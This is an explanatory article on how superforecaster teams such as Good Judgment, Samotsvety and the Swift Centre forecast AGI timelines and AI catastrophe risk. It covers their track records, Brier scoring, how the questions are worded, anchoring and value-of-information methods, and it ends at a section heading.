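# Superforecaster Teams Commissioned to Forecast AI

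## Who the superforecaster teams are and what their reputation rests on

A superforecaster is a person with an unusually accurate forecasting record, measured by scoring the probabilities they stated against what happened. The word comes from a research tournament that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the winning team, now uses it as its own label. In recent years, funders, research groups and policy bodies have asked superforecaster teams when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The teams that come up most often are Good Judgment's superforecasters, an informal group called Samotsvety, and a nonprofit called the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting.

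Most members of superforecaster teams are generalists who have forecast accurately on many subjects and do not work on AI. Clients hire them for their records of predicting wars, elections, economic policy and epidemics, so judging their AI forecasts has to start with those records.

### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament. Five teams and a control group assigned probabilities to hundreds of questions (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Most questions concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers looked for questions on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%.

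The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They recruited thousands of unpaid volunteers online. The volunteers were 83% male and 74% American, with an average age of forty, and more than half had postgraduate training. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into teams with their own forums for the following year. It chose them on past accuracy alone. For its official forecasts, the project pooled its volunteers' probabilities and then pushed the pooled figure closer to 0% or 100%, a step known as extremizing.

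### How to read a Brier score

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (van Gelder, 2015, *Brier score composition*). Lower scores are better. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, because that forecast scores the same either way.

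IARPA used an older version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. A yes-or-no question therefore counts once for "yes" and once for "no", and the scale runs from 0 to 2. The 80% forecast above scores 0.08 on this scale. A client comparing teams' scores should first check which scale each team uses.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about four in five of the events they gave an 80% chance happened. Calibration is useful, but it can take little skill. Someone who knows that half the questions on a site resolve to "yes" can answer 50% to every one and be perfectly calibrated while telling the client nothing. The Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1 with lower being better, also improves when forecasts move away from 50% in the right direction. A calibrated forecaster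 who always says 80% averages 0.16, and one who always says 93% averages about 0.065.

A little algebra shows what such scores can compare. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term depends only on the question. Even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.0475 on an event with a true chance of 5%, and 0.25 on a coin toss. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore very weak evidence of who is better, since a mediocre team with easy questions can get a better score than an excellent team with hard ones.

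Rescaled versions of the Brier score also depend on how hard the questions were. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose an easier-to-read "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, on which always answering 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. They put superforecasters at 70.6% on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting accuracy run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI studies forecasting and recruits both superforecasters and specialists.

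### What the project achieved

Most of the margins people quote about the tournament come from Tetlock. Kokotajlo collects them and infers that "better by 30%" means a Brier score 30% lower. Several of the comparisons involve prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

| Who did better | Than whom | Margin |
|---|---|---|
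| Good Judgment Project, year 1 | IARPA's control group | 60% |
| Good Judgment Project, year 2 | IARPA's control group | 78% |
| Good Judgment Project | University-affiliated rivals, among them Michigan and MIT | 30% to 70% |
| Good Judgment Project | A prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information | 25% to 30% |
| Teams of ordinary forecasters | The wisdom of the crowd | about 10% |
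| Prediction markets | Teams of ordinary forecasters | about 20% |
| Teams of superforecasters | Prediction markets | 15% to 30% |

Only the last row is specifically about superforecasters. The first four describe the project's official output, which reflected both the forecasters and the pooling and extremizing of their forecasts. The last three rows form a chain, and if their percentages can be multiplied (they may not be if the questions differed), teams of superforecasters scored 39% to 50% lower than the crowd.

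Some people are better than others at forecasting geopolitical questions, and a good record on one batch of questions predicts a good record on the next. Roughly 70% of one year's superforecasters made the top 2% again the next year, compared with the 2% or so expected by chance. That figure somewhat overstates individual skill, because by then the project had put them into teams with each other, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. But accuracy in one year also correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next across all the forecasters, most of whom were not moved to superforecaster teams.

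Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Part of the skill seems teachable. The project gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers about an hour of reading on probability, and that group did better in all four years. When forecasters labelled which of the taught principles they had used, only comparison classes (asking how often events of the same kind have happened before) were significantly associated with better forecasts.

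Two features of the tournament's design affect how well its results carry over to AI. First, volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked while a question was open, and the tournament averaged their scores over those days, so it rewarded following the news closely as well as making good first judgments. A client who collects one round of forecasts about 2050 gets only the first judgments. The second feature is the time horizon. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty, and that the tournament does not directly show how predictable advanced AI is.

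The company's publicity makes a stronger claim than Tetlock does. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, the company claims on its track-record page that superforecasters outperformed CIA analysts with access to classified information by roughly 30%. Tetlock's figure was "25 or 30 percent", but he was comparing the project's pooled forecast with prices in a market where analysts from across the intelligence community traded. The result therefore reflects both the quality of the forecasters and the quality of the method for combining their forecasts. It is impressive for volunteers without access to classified information, but it does not establish that a typical superforecaster beats a typical analyst by 30%. It also has no bearing on how superforecasters compare with specialists in a technical field, whom the market did not set out to recruit.

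### Good Judgment Inc

Good Judgment Inc sells forecasts and training. Its professional panel still includes veterans of the IARPA tournament, but the company has continued to name new superforecasters since then. Gregory Lewis, a former public health doctor, became one in 2021. The term "superforecaster" now covers both the top 2% of IARPA's volunteers, whose results researchers have published and scrutinized, and later recruits, whose records the company itself has judged.

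The company also has a public site, Good Judgment Open, where anyone can forecast and sponsors such as the Harvard Kennedy School have run challenges. Many forecasters outside the company quote their scores from it, usually, and rightly, next to the median score on the same questions. The company's regular business remains close to the subjects of the original tournament. Its review of 2024, kept in copy on Longterm Wiki, opens with shifts in monetary policy and volatile elections. AI commissions came later and are a small part of the record. The best known is a review of Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

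### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a forecasting team named after a Soviet band. Its main founders were Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* entry. They built their reputation as a team on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting platform that began at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was later renamed INFER.

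Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that the group placed first in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team. It also reports first place in 2021 with a score of −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's own "Pro Forecasters". A relative score compares a forecaster with others on the same questions, so choosing easy questions gives no advantage. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the rest.

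Two Brier scores on a single question can differ by at most 2, even on the older scale, so −3.259 must be a running total over many questions. Such a total grows with the number of questions a team answers as well as with its accuracy. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its front page, called the team "around twice as good as the next-best team" on this measure. The totals give a ratio of nearly four in 2021 and nearly fifteen in 2020, but the 2020 ratio doesn't mean Samotsvety was fifteen times as accurate. It is more impressive that the same people won twice running, because lucky winners tend to slip back. Their individual places were fifth, sixth and seventh in the first season and first, second, fourth and fifth in the second.

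The members' scores on Good Judgment Open also support the group's reputation. The twelve members who list a Brier score have scores between 18% and 37% lower than the median on the same questions. Other entries on the page are weaker evidence, as the group acknowledges. It attributes its fourth place on the betting site Insight Prediction to "one (1) large bet" that Russia would invade Ukraine.

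The member list has sixteen people, and most of the profiles date from May 2023. They include an economist in training, a philosopher, a finance professional and several people from public health. At least two members work in AI, so "generalist" doesn't fully describe them. Alex Lyzhov is a doctoral student in machine learning and takes part mainly in the AI forecasts because of that expertise. Lifland works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

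Samotsvety is a loose consultancy whose members have other jobs. In 2021 its three founders wrote a report for the AI lending company Upstart on whether to use prediction markets inside the firm. In January 2023 the research group Epoch asked the team to update its estimates of when AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive. The team has also made forecasts without a client. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion in the following month at 24 in a million.

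Samotsvety also publishes some of its failures. One of its forecasters gave 81% to one outcome in *Moore v. Harper*, a US Supreme Court case on state legislatures' power over elections, and the court decided otherwise. The forecast received a penalty of 0.66 on the 0 to 1 scale. Calibrated forecasters should miss about one in five such calls, so this miss alone doesn't prove the forecast was bad. The forecaster wrote a post-mortem anyway, because by that reasoning no forecast could ever count as wrong. It attributes the miss to a poorly chosen base rate (the frequency of such outcomes in the past), too little adjustment for the details of the case, and bias.

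The track-record page does not break its scores down by subject or by how far ahead the forecasts were. Seasonal standings count only questions that have already closed, so first place in 2021 was based on fairly short-range forecasts. Samotsvety's probabilities for AI in 2070 or 2100 gain credibility from these results, even though the results do not include them.

In February 2026, the newest post on the group's site was from October 2024. It gave seven forecasters' estimates of what might kill more than a million people in a single year of the coming decade. The front page still invited consulting requests in July 2026. A prospective client has reason to ask who would do the forecasting, because particular people achieved the wins of 2020 and 2021.

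### The Swift Centre

Michael Story, a superforecaster and former managing director at Good Judgment, founded the Swift Centre to apply forecasting research to practical problems. According to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* entry, the nonprofit had received $2 million by July 2022 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. James Newport, the Centre's executive director, has led projects with the UK government and Google DeepMind. He was previously head of policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A client with an AI question would want to know about that role, though it is no reason to dismiss the Centre's forecasts.

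The Swift Centre says on its *Who we are* page that its forecasters include top performers from the IARPA tournament, from the forecasting site Metaculus and from Foretell. Their discussions follow Chatham House rules, under which nobody may reveal who said what or who took part. The Centre says this helps people speak freely and resist groupthink. When the panel cannot agree, the Centre publishes the range of probabilities and the dissenting views. Outsiders can look up Samotsvety's individual members, but the Swift Centre's anonymity prevents them from checking the records of the people behind a given forecast, so they have to rely on the Centre's collective results.

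In his account of those results for 2025, Newport (2026) writes that the Centre correctly forecast that India and Pakistan would not fight a significant war, that the H5N1 bird flu would not become a devastating pandemic, and that the oil market would withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran. All three forecasts were that a disaster would not happen, so anyone who gave low odds to every catastrophe in the headlines could claim the same successes and, by the algebra above, would have a very good Brier score. Newport also makes a more interesting claim, that the Centre saw the rising risk of US engagement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press did. He gives no probability or date for this forecast, so readers cannot tell how far ahead the Centre was or how confident it was.

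Even a proper score would need a good many questions behind it. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% on each of twelve unrelated questions. The expected score is 0.16. The actual score depends on how many of the twelve go wrong, and each miss adds 0.05:

- With no misses, which happens about 7% of the time, the score is 0.04 and the forecaster looks like a prodigy.
- With five or more misses, which also happens about 7% of the time, the score is 0.29 or worse, and the forecaster would have done better by answering 50% throughout.

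A weaker forecaster, equally well calibrated, who can only reach 70% confidence should expect a score of 0.21. That is 0.05 worse than the stronger forecaster's expected score, and in a set of twelve questions, a single question having the opposite outcome would move the stronger forecaster's score by the same amount. Over twelve questions, the standard deviation from luck alone is about 0.07, larger than the gap. Over a hundred, it falls to 0.024, and a difference of this size starts to become detectable. Related questions make the problem worse, since twelve forecasts about the same war may amount to two or three independent tests. A published average over a dozen or so settled questions can expose a reckless forecaster but can't distinguish a very good team from a decent one. A client who sees a small team quote a Brier score should ask for the number of questions and for other people's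 scores on the same set.

Newport lists ten questions that the Centre is watching for 2026. Several concern AI: whether OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX will sell shares to the public, whether any system will pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2 (a test built from abstract visual puzzles), and whether a freely available Chinese model will beat the closed Western ones at completing long tasks unaided. He reports what the bullish and the sceptical forecasters think, and he calls some outcomes unlikely. But he gives no percentage for any of the ten, so the article adds nothing to the Centre's record.

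### Other panels, and the people they share

Metaculus has its own paid forecasters, called Pro Forecasters. To become one, a person needs scores in the top 2% of users, at least a year's experience and a history of explaining forecasts in writing, according to FAS's *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Hypermind, another outside platform, runs prediction markets. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, at the research organisation RAND, now runs the platform that began as CSET-Foretell. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* profiles one of its Pro Forecasters, Lennart Heim, a specialist in the computing power behind AI.

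Some forecasters belong to several of these teams. Good Judgment has designated eight of the sixteen people on Samotsvety's list as superforecasters, and two of those eight also forecast for the Swift Centre. In *About*, deneufville, a veteran of the IARPA tournament, reports working for Good Judgment, Metaculus and the Swift Centre at the same time. A client who commissions two of the teams to check one against the other may be paying some of the same forecasters twice, and should give the teams' agreement less weight than agreement between two independent opinions.

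## How the client frames the questions

Before the teams can forecast, the client has to decide what counts as advanced AI and as a catastrophe, what the forecasters should assume, and what date the forecast runs to. These choices can change the answer severalfold. In its final round, in May 2023, Good Judgment's panel gave 1% to an AI catastrophe on one question and 6% on another. The two figures are compatible because the questions had different deadlines, assumptions and definitions of catastrophe.

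### Three definitions of AGI

Many commissions begin with the arrival of AGI, and they have defined it in at least three ways.

For Good Judgment's panel, AGI would exist when computer programs could do, for $25 an hour or less, any job that a human can do. Different programs could do different jobs.

The FTX Foundation used a looser test, which Nick Beckstead of its Future Fund published in September 2022. His thought experiment starts from the same $25 programs and adds companies run entirely by AIs. He counts AGI as having arrived once AI systems power a "comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)", whether or not they can do every job. Beckstead thinks AI that automated scientific research would probably qualify.

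Samotsvety's 2023 forecast for Epoch used an adversarial Turing test to define AGI. Acting in good faith, judges try to identify the machine and human contestants try to show that they are human. The contestants must be better at knowledge questions than 95% of the population, and they can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human contestants. AGI arrives when someone develops a system capable of passing, even if nobody holds the test.

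Suppose a company releases a system that does every kind of desk work for $5 an hour and runs research programmes better than people do. It can't repair a boiler, and it answers so fast and knows so much that any judge can tell within a minute that it isn't human. The system fails the Turing test, and it isn't AGI by Good Judgment's definition, because some people repair boilers for a living. It would still count as AGI under the FTX definition if it led to enough growth.

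A system that passes for a well-informed human in any conversation but costs $400 an hour to run would meet Samotsvety's definition of AGI but fail Good Judgment's on price. A system that could do any job for $20 an hour, but that governments and customers kept out of most workplaces, would meet Good Judgment's definition but not the FTX one until the transformation that definition requires had happened. Any of the three kinds of AGI could arrive first, so a client can't convert a forecast made under one definition into a forecast under another.

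A team's own forecasts can also be hard to compare when the wording of the question changes. Samotsvety compared its 2023 probability of AGI by 2100, about 80%, with the 73% it gave in 2022, and attributed such increases to more time for thought and more experience with new AI systems. But the 2022 question used the FTX definition of AGI and the 2023 question used the Turing test, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

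Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable. It told forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" to avoid annoying edge cases. This saves the panel time, but each forecaster may then be answering a slightly different question. It also makes the question harder to resolve, because resolving it means applying rules written in advance to decide whether the event happened, and "in spirit" leaves much of the rule unwritten.

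*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful routine that FRI's question writers used. They drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where it would resolve to "yes" although the event of interest had not happened, or to "no" although it had. (For a client who cares about jobs, the $400 impersonator is a false "yes" under the Turing test, and the $5 desk worker is a false "no".) They also considered how easily someone could settle the question and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They turned a vague worry about AI shutting people out of ordinary life into a list of thresholds, including AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

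A client who can't choose between two definitions can ask for a forecast under each. One of Good Judgment's reviewers seems to have done this unprompted, giving separate answers for two meanings of "strategic awareness", a term from Joe Carlsmith's description of an APS system (an AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness). The results spreadsheet averages the two sets of answers, which discards a direct measurement of how much the definition mattered.

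Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for Good Judgment's review, defined AGI differently again in its 2023 essay contest, as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. It added that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. A client with that interest may do better to ask about the threat directly, without mentioning AGI.

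### What the forecasters should assume

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming that another has or has not occurred. Quoting that probability without the assumption can badly mislead readers.

In 2022 Samotsvety forecast the chance of transformative AI by 2100, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". (TAI, or transformative AI, usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The forecasters had to set aside every future in which, say, a nuclear war or a pandemic ends AI development first. If *c* is the chance of such an earlier catastrophe, then

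P(TAI by 2100) = (1 − *c*) × P(TAI by 2100, barring earlier catastrophe).

The panel gave TAI an 81% chance assuming no earlier catastrophe, and gave AGI by 2100 a 73% chance without that assumption. If TAI and AGI meant the same thing, a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe would account for the whole gap, since 0.9 × 0.81 is about 0.73. The terms differ slightly, so 10% is only a rough guide to how likely the panel thought such a catastrophe was.

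The same issue came up in the 2023 round, which had no such exclusion. Two of the eight forecasters named no year by which they would be 90% sure of AGI, because they put the chance of its ever arriving between 80% and 90%. They thought some other disaster might come first. Samotsvety also thought that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan.

Questions about catastrophe usually assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Good Judgment's panel put the chance of catastrophe at 6% on that assumption. It also gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by then. Multiplying the two gives 2.4% for AGI arriving by 2070 and then leading to a catastrophe. This is an approximation, because both figures are medians and no single forecaster necessarily gave both. A funder comparing AI with other dangers needs something like the 2.4%, plus an allowance for AGI that arrives later.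 The 6% is more useful to someone planning what to do if AGI is on its way.

The FTX definition complicates the assumption further, because Beckstead specifies that any AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential automatically counts as AGI. Take a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of economically transformative AI by 2070 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it comes. The forecaster also gives a 2% chance that transformative AI doesn't come but a more limited AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe. If AGI means only transformative AI, the forecaster's probability of catastrophe given AGI is 10%. Under the FTX definition, the limited AI also counts as AGI, so the same beliefs give (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 0.52, or about 13%.

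### Which catastrophe, and by when

Several commissions have asked for what sounds like the same probability, the chance that AI ruins humanity's future. The wordings differ.

| Question | Assumption | What counts | Deadline for the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, for the Future Fund | AGI by 2070 | Extinction or drastically reduced potential, through loss of control of AGI | None stated |
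| Samotsvety, for the FTX Foundation | AGI by 2070 | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None stated |
| Samotsvety, on takeover | No catastrophe before APS systems | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 |
| Good Judgment, supplementary question | AGI by 2070 | Extinction or drastically reduced potential, through loss of control of AGI | 2200 |
| Good Judgment, review of Carlsmith's argument | None for the overall figure | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and this is an existential catastrophe | 2070 |

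In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend and take power from them. Existential catastrophe from AI is a wider category that also includes misuse. Beckstead's announcement describes people with an edge in AI acquiring massive power and using it to do lasting damage. A permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI would therefore count under Samotsvety's FTX question but not under its takeover question. Eli Lifland, who ran the survey, calls the difference "non-negligible" in his own forecast, although he gives most weight to misaligned takeovers.

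FRI has used a much narrower event, extinction. McCaslin and colleagues define it as a world population below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. If AI took permanent control and left eight billion people alive with no say in their future, that could count as an existential catastrophe under every wording in the table, but not as extinction.

If the yearly risk stays constant, a 1% risk between 2023 and 2070 becomes about 3.7% when the deadline is extended to 2200. AI risk is unlikely to be constant, because a catastrophe from AGI can't happen before AGI exists. Good Judgment's panel gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070, so if AGI arrives by 2070, there is about a 70% chance that it arrives after 2043. In those cases, a catastrophe that took thirty years to unfold after AGI arrived would happen too late to count in a question ending in 2070.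 A question with no deadline would count it, but may never resolve to "no".

A client also chooses whether to ask for one number or to break the question into steps. Good Judgment's review had six steps, and forecasters were to estimate each one assuming that all the earlier ones had come true. One reviewer answered 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5% and 6%, which multiply to about 0.007%, but gave an overall probability of 5%. The last three answers look like estimates made without the required assumptions. A client can catch this by multiplying each forecaster's answers, comparing the product with the overall probability, and asking about any large gap while the forecaster is still available. In a related check, FRI's survey automatically prompted people to revise mathematically impossible combinations of answers.

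Even the unit of the answer may matter for very small probabilities. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discusses a gap of six orders of magnitude between answers in percentages and answers in odds. The commenter expects a smaller effect among specialists and an even smaller one among superforecasters. A client shouldn't rely on a comment as evidence, but can easily check for the effect by asking half the panel for a percentage and the other half for "one in how many?".

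### What the forecasters read first

Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI before they gave their probabilities. Those short of time skimmed it or watched a presentation, and the group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Good Judgment's reviewers read the same report because they were commissioned to review it. Two of the best-known sets of AI forecasts therefore come from people who had studied the same report, whose author takes the danger seriously and gives his own probability for every step of the argument.

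The obvious worry is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have already seen. Removing the numbers would prevent that, but the arguments could still be one-sided, and a report's chain of steps could still lead forecasters to neglect other routes to the outcome. Samotsvety was aware of part of this problem. It says that between the two rounds its members considered, among other things, how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments that reach them.

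The client's own opinion can also anchor forecasters. Beckstead's announcement defines AGI on the same page that lists his probabilities, including 15% for a catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's post links to that page for the full definition, so a forecaster who followed the link to read it would have seen the client's answer. Samotsvety's panel gave 38%, more than double Beckstead's figure, so any anchoring effect was far from overwhelming. This is only modestly reassuring, because the panel was forecasting a wider category of catastrophe and might have gone higher still without the 15% in view.

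To test for anchoring, a client can split the panel at random and give one group the report as published and the other a copy without the probabilities. The difference between the two groups' answers is an estimate of how much the published probabilities shift forecasts. A third group could read a sceptical report, which would test the effect of the arguments. Asking everyone for a forecast before and after reading is simpler, but it can't separate anchoring from learning, since good arguments also change people's minds.

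This test is weak with small panels. On Samotsvety's 2023 question about AGI by 2050, the forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With four people in each half, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 11 × √(2/4), or about 8 points, so only a difference of about 16 points would stand out. With twenty in each half, about 7 points would be enough. Answers about catastrophe vary far more (from 4% to 98% on the FTX question), so testing them would take larger groups. A client with eight forecasters could repeat the test over several commissions, or give everyone the strongest report on each side. The client could also randomize the order of the questions, as McCaslin and colleagues did within each part of their survey, so that the same early question doesn't influence everyone's later answers.

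### Questions close enough to act on

However well a question is worded, the forecast isn't worth buying if no plausible answer would change what the client does. The Future Fund guarded against this. Alongside its 15% estimate for catastrophe, Beckstead gave the values that would significantly change the fund's thinking, 7% and 35%. A convincing case for 12% would have made little difference, but one for 5% could have redirected a great deal of money. The fund never got to act on the answers, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the team resigned.

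The Swift Centre tried to make its forecasts useful by keeping them close to the present. In February 2026 it launched an AI policy challenge built on five forecasts by its professional team, all about possible events in the next 18 to 24 months. The subjects were:

- how autonomously the most advanced AI systems can act
- structural changes to jobs in UK finance and IT
- the risk of a crash in an "AI bubble"
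- decisions by G20 countries on weapons that operate without a human in the loop
- biological threats that language models help to create.

The plan was to send entrants the forecasts and detailed rationales at the start of March, with a deadline of 6 April. Each entrant chose one forecast, considered its causes and uncertainties, and wrote a short brief giving a UK Secretary of State up to three options and a recommendation. Entrants had to cover the risks and costs of each option and how to carry it out. The Centre kept the questions fairly high-level so that entrants could develop different policies.

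It received 29 submissions, according to the Swift Centre's account of the results. Judges from the UK and the US, with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy, graded them. The four that the Centre highlights are about India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market, British doctrine on autonomous weapons, autonomous cyber attacks, and deaths from outbreaks attributed to language models. None is about jobs in finance and IT. The Centre put the team's five probabilities on a dashboard with the submissions. Its launch post and its account of the results describe the forecast topics but omit the probabilities.

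James Newport, who ran the challenge, explains the format by describing an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He thinks most AI safety work stops after identifying and publicizing a problem, and that drafting advice a minister could use has more effect. In his view, making policy means predicting what is likely to happen and how an intervention would change that. The Centre's forecasts covered only the first prediction. The second requires two conditional forecasts, such as the chance that G20 countries restrict autonomous weapons if Britain proposes a treaty and the chance if it doesn't. The published outline of the brief doesn't mention such a pair, which a client paying for the forecasters' time should request.

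The short horizon also has the advantage of falling within the two years or so over which geopolitical forecasters have shown skill. It should be possible to score the forecasts by early 2028, provided the Centre wrote clear resolution rules. But a client mainly concerned with 2070 or 2100 needs to know which events of the next few years bear on that concern.

### Measuring how much a question would tell the client

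McCaslin and colleagues developed a way to find such events. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change their estimate considerably. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone who produced one of the most valuable questions. FRI's writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

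The study ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their probability on another. For a short-run event *c* and a long-run outcome *U*, the forecaster gives P(*U*), P(*c*) and P(*U* given *c*), which together determine the probability of *U* if *c* doesn't happen.

For example, say a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 2% and sees a 20% chance of a warning sign that would raise the estimate to 6%. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate must fall to 1%, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 percentage points.

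The study used a version from information theory. The size of a change from *p* to *q* is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

and value of information is the average of *D* over the two possible answers, weighted by their chances. Dividing by the most that any question could achieve gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average. Here are three invented events for the forecaster who starts at 2%.

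| Event | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Expected change | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible warning sign | 20% | 6% | 1% | 1.6 points | 8% |
| Alarming but very unlikely event | 0.1% | 30% | 1.97% | 0.06 points | 0.6% |
| Even chance, barely relevant | 50% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.1% |

The question about the plausible warning sign ranks first on both measures. The other two questions swap second and third place, because the information-theory measure gives extra weight to large changes.

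Eight superforecasters, seven of them designated as such by Good Judgment, rated a selection of the interview questions and ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (*p* = .025). Among questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven but was not statistically significant.

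The ratio of nine probably overstates the method's advantage. The same eight people had already given one-minute ratings of all 75 questions, and those ratings helped decide which ones reached the comparison. The platform questions qualified mainly by popularity, and nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. One person can also dominate an average over eight. The top question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out of voting, banking or free movement, removed 3.55% of the uncertainty on average, but one superforecaster's figure was 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%.

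The individual ratings are still useful to a client choosing questions. The superforecasters gave a 43% chance to an AI passing a well-known Turing test bet before 2030, and said a pass would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by only 1.1. A client worried about extinction would therefore learn very little from their forecast of a Turing test, however carefully it was worded. A related question, whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, removed 4.19% of the specialists' uncertainty and 0.14% of the superforecasters', though only four specialists answered it. How useful a question is to a client can therefore depend heavily on whose beliefs the client shares.

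The full method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A client can borrow the cheapest part by adding to each short-run question, "If this happens, what is your probability of the long-run outcome?" Forecasters need time to answer this. The study's main survey allowed about 20 minutes per question, and its quick first ratings only weakly predicted the later ones.

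Working through such conditions may also change the forecasts. The superforecasters averaged 0.25% for extinction in July 2023. When seven of them worked through sixteen combinations of events the following year, the average was 0.94%, mostly because one had moved from 1% to 4.2%. The study doesn't show whether the exercise or the intervening news caused the increase. It also relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which can first be properly tested when its questions begin to resolve in 2030.

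## Running the panel and combining its forecasts

Members of a forecasting panel usually start from a base rate, make private forecasts, write down their reasons, discuss them, and revise their forecasts. Someone then combines the revised probabilities into a single figure. How they are combined hardly matters for forecasts near 30%, but it can change the figure tenfold for a catastrophe that most of the panel puts below 1%.

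### From a base rate to a final forecast

Kokotajlo summarizes Tetlock's account of how superforecasters approach a question. They break it into parts that are easier to estimate, look up how often similar events have happened, and adjust cautiously for the specifics of the case. Then they look for other people's views, repeat the process until it stops helping, and merge the results.

Finding a base rate for AGI is hard because it has never happened. One option is Laplace's rule, which some of Samotsvety's forecasters still gave weight to in 2023. If something has not happened in *n* years of trying, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the count starts in 1956, when AI research became a field, 67 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2022, so the rule gives 8/76, or about 11%, for the eight years from 2023 to 2030. If the count starts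 in 2012, when deep learning took off, the rule gives 8/20, or 40%. A client should therefore ask each forecaster for their starting base rate as well as their final forecast.

Next, the forecasters each make a private forecast before seeing anyone else's. They write down their reasons so that the others can find mistakes and the client can try to understand why two forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed said it is common during discussion to appoint a "red team" to look for arguments against the apparent consensus. The forecasters then revise their forecasts, ideally in private again.

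When Good Judgment reviewed Carlsmith's argument, its reviewers first worked in isolation, in September 2022. The company then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other, added more superforecasters, and reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last update. Its final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts. It is hard to tell from them how much the discussion changed the forecasts, because the panel had also grown and eight months of AI news had passed. A client who wants to measure the discussion's effect should compare the same people's forecasts from just before and just after it.

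### What training and teamwork added

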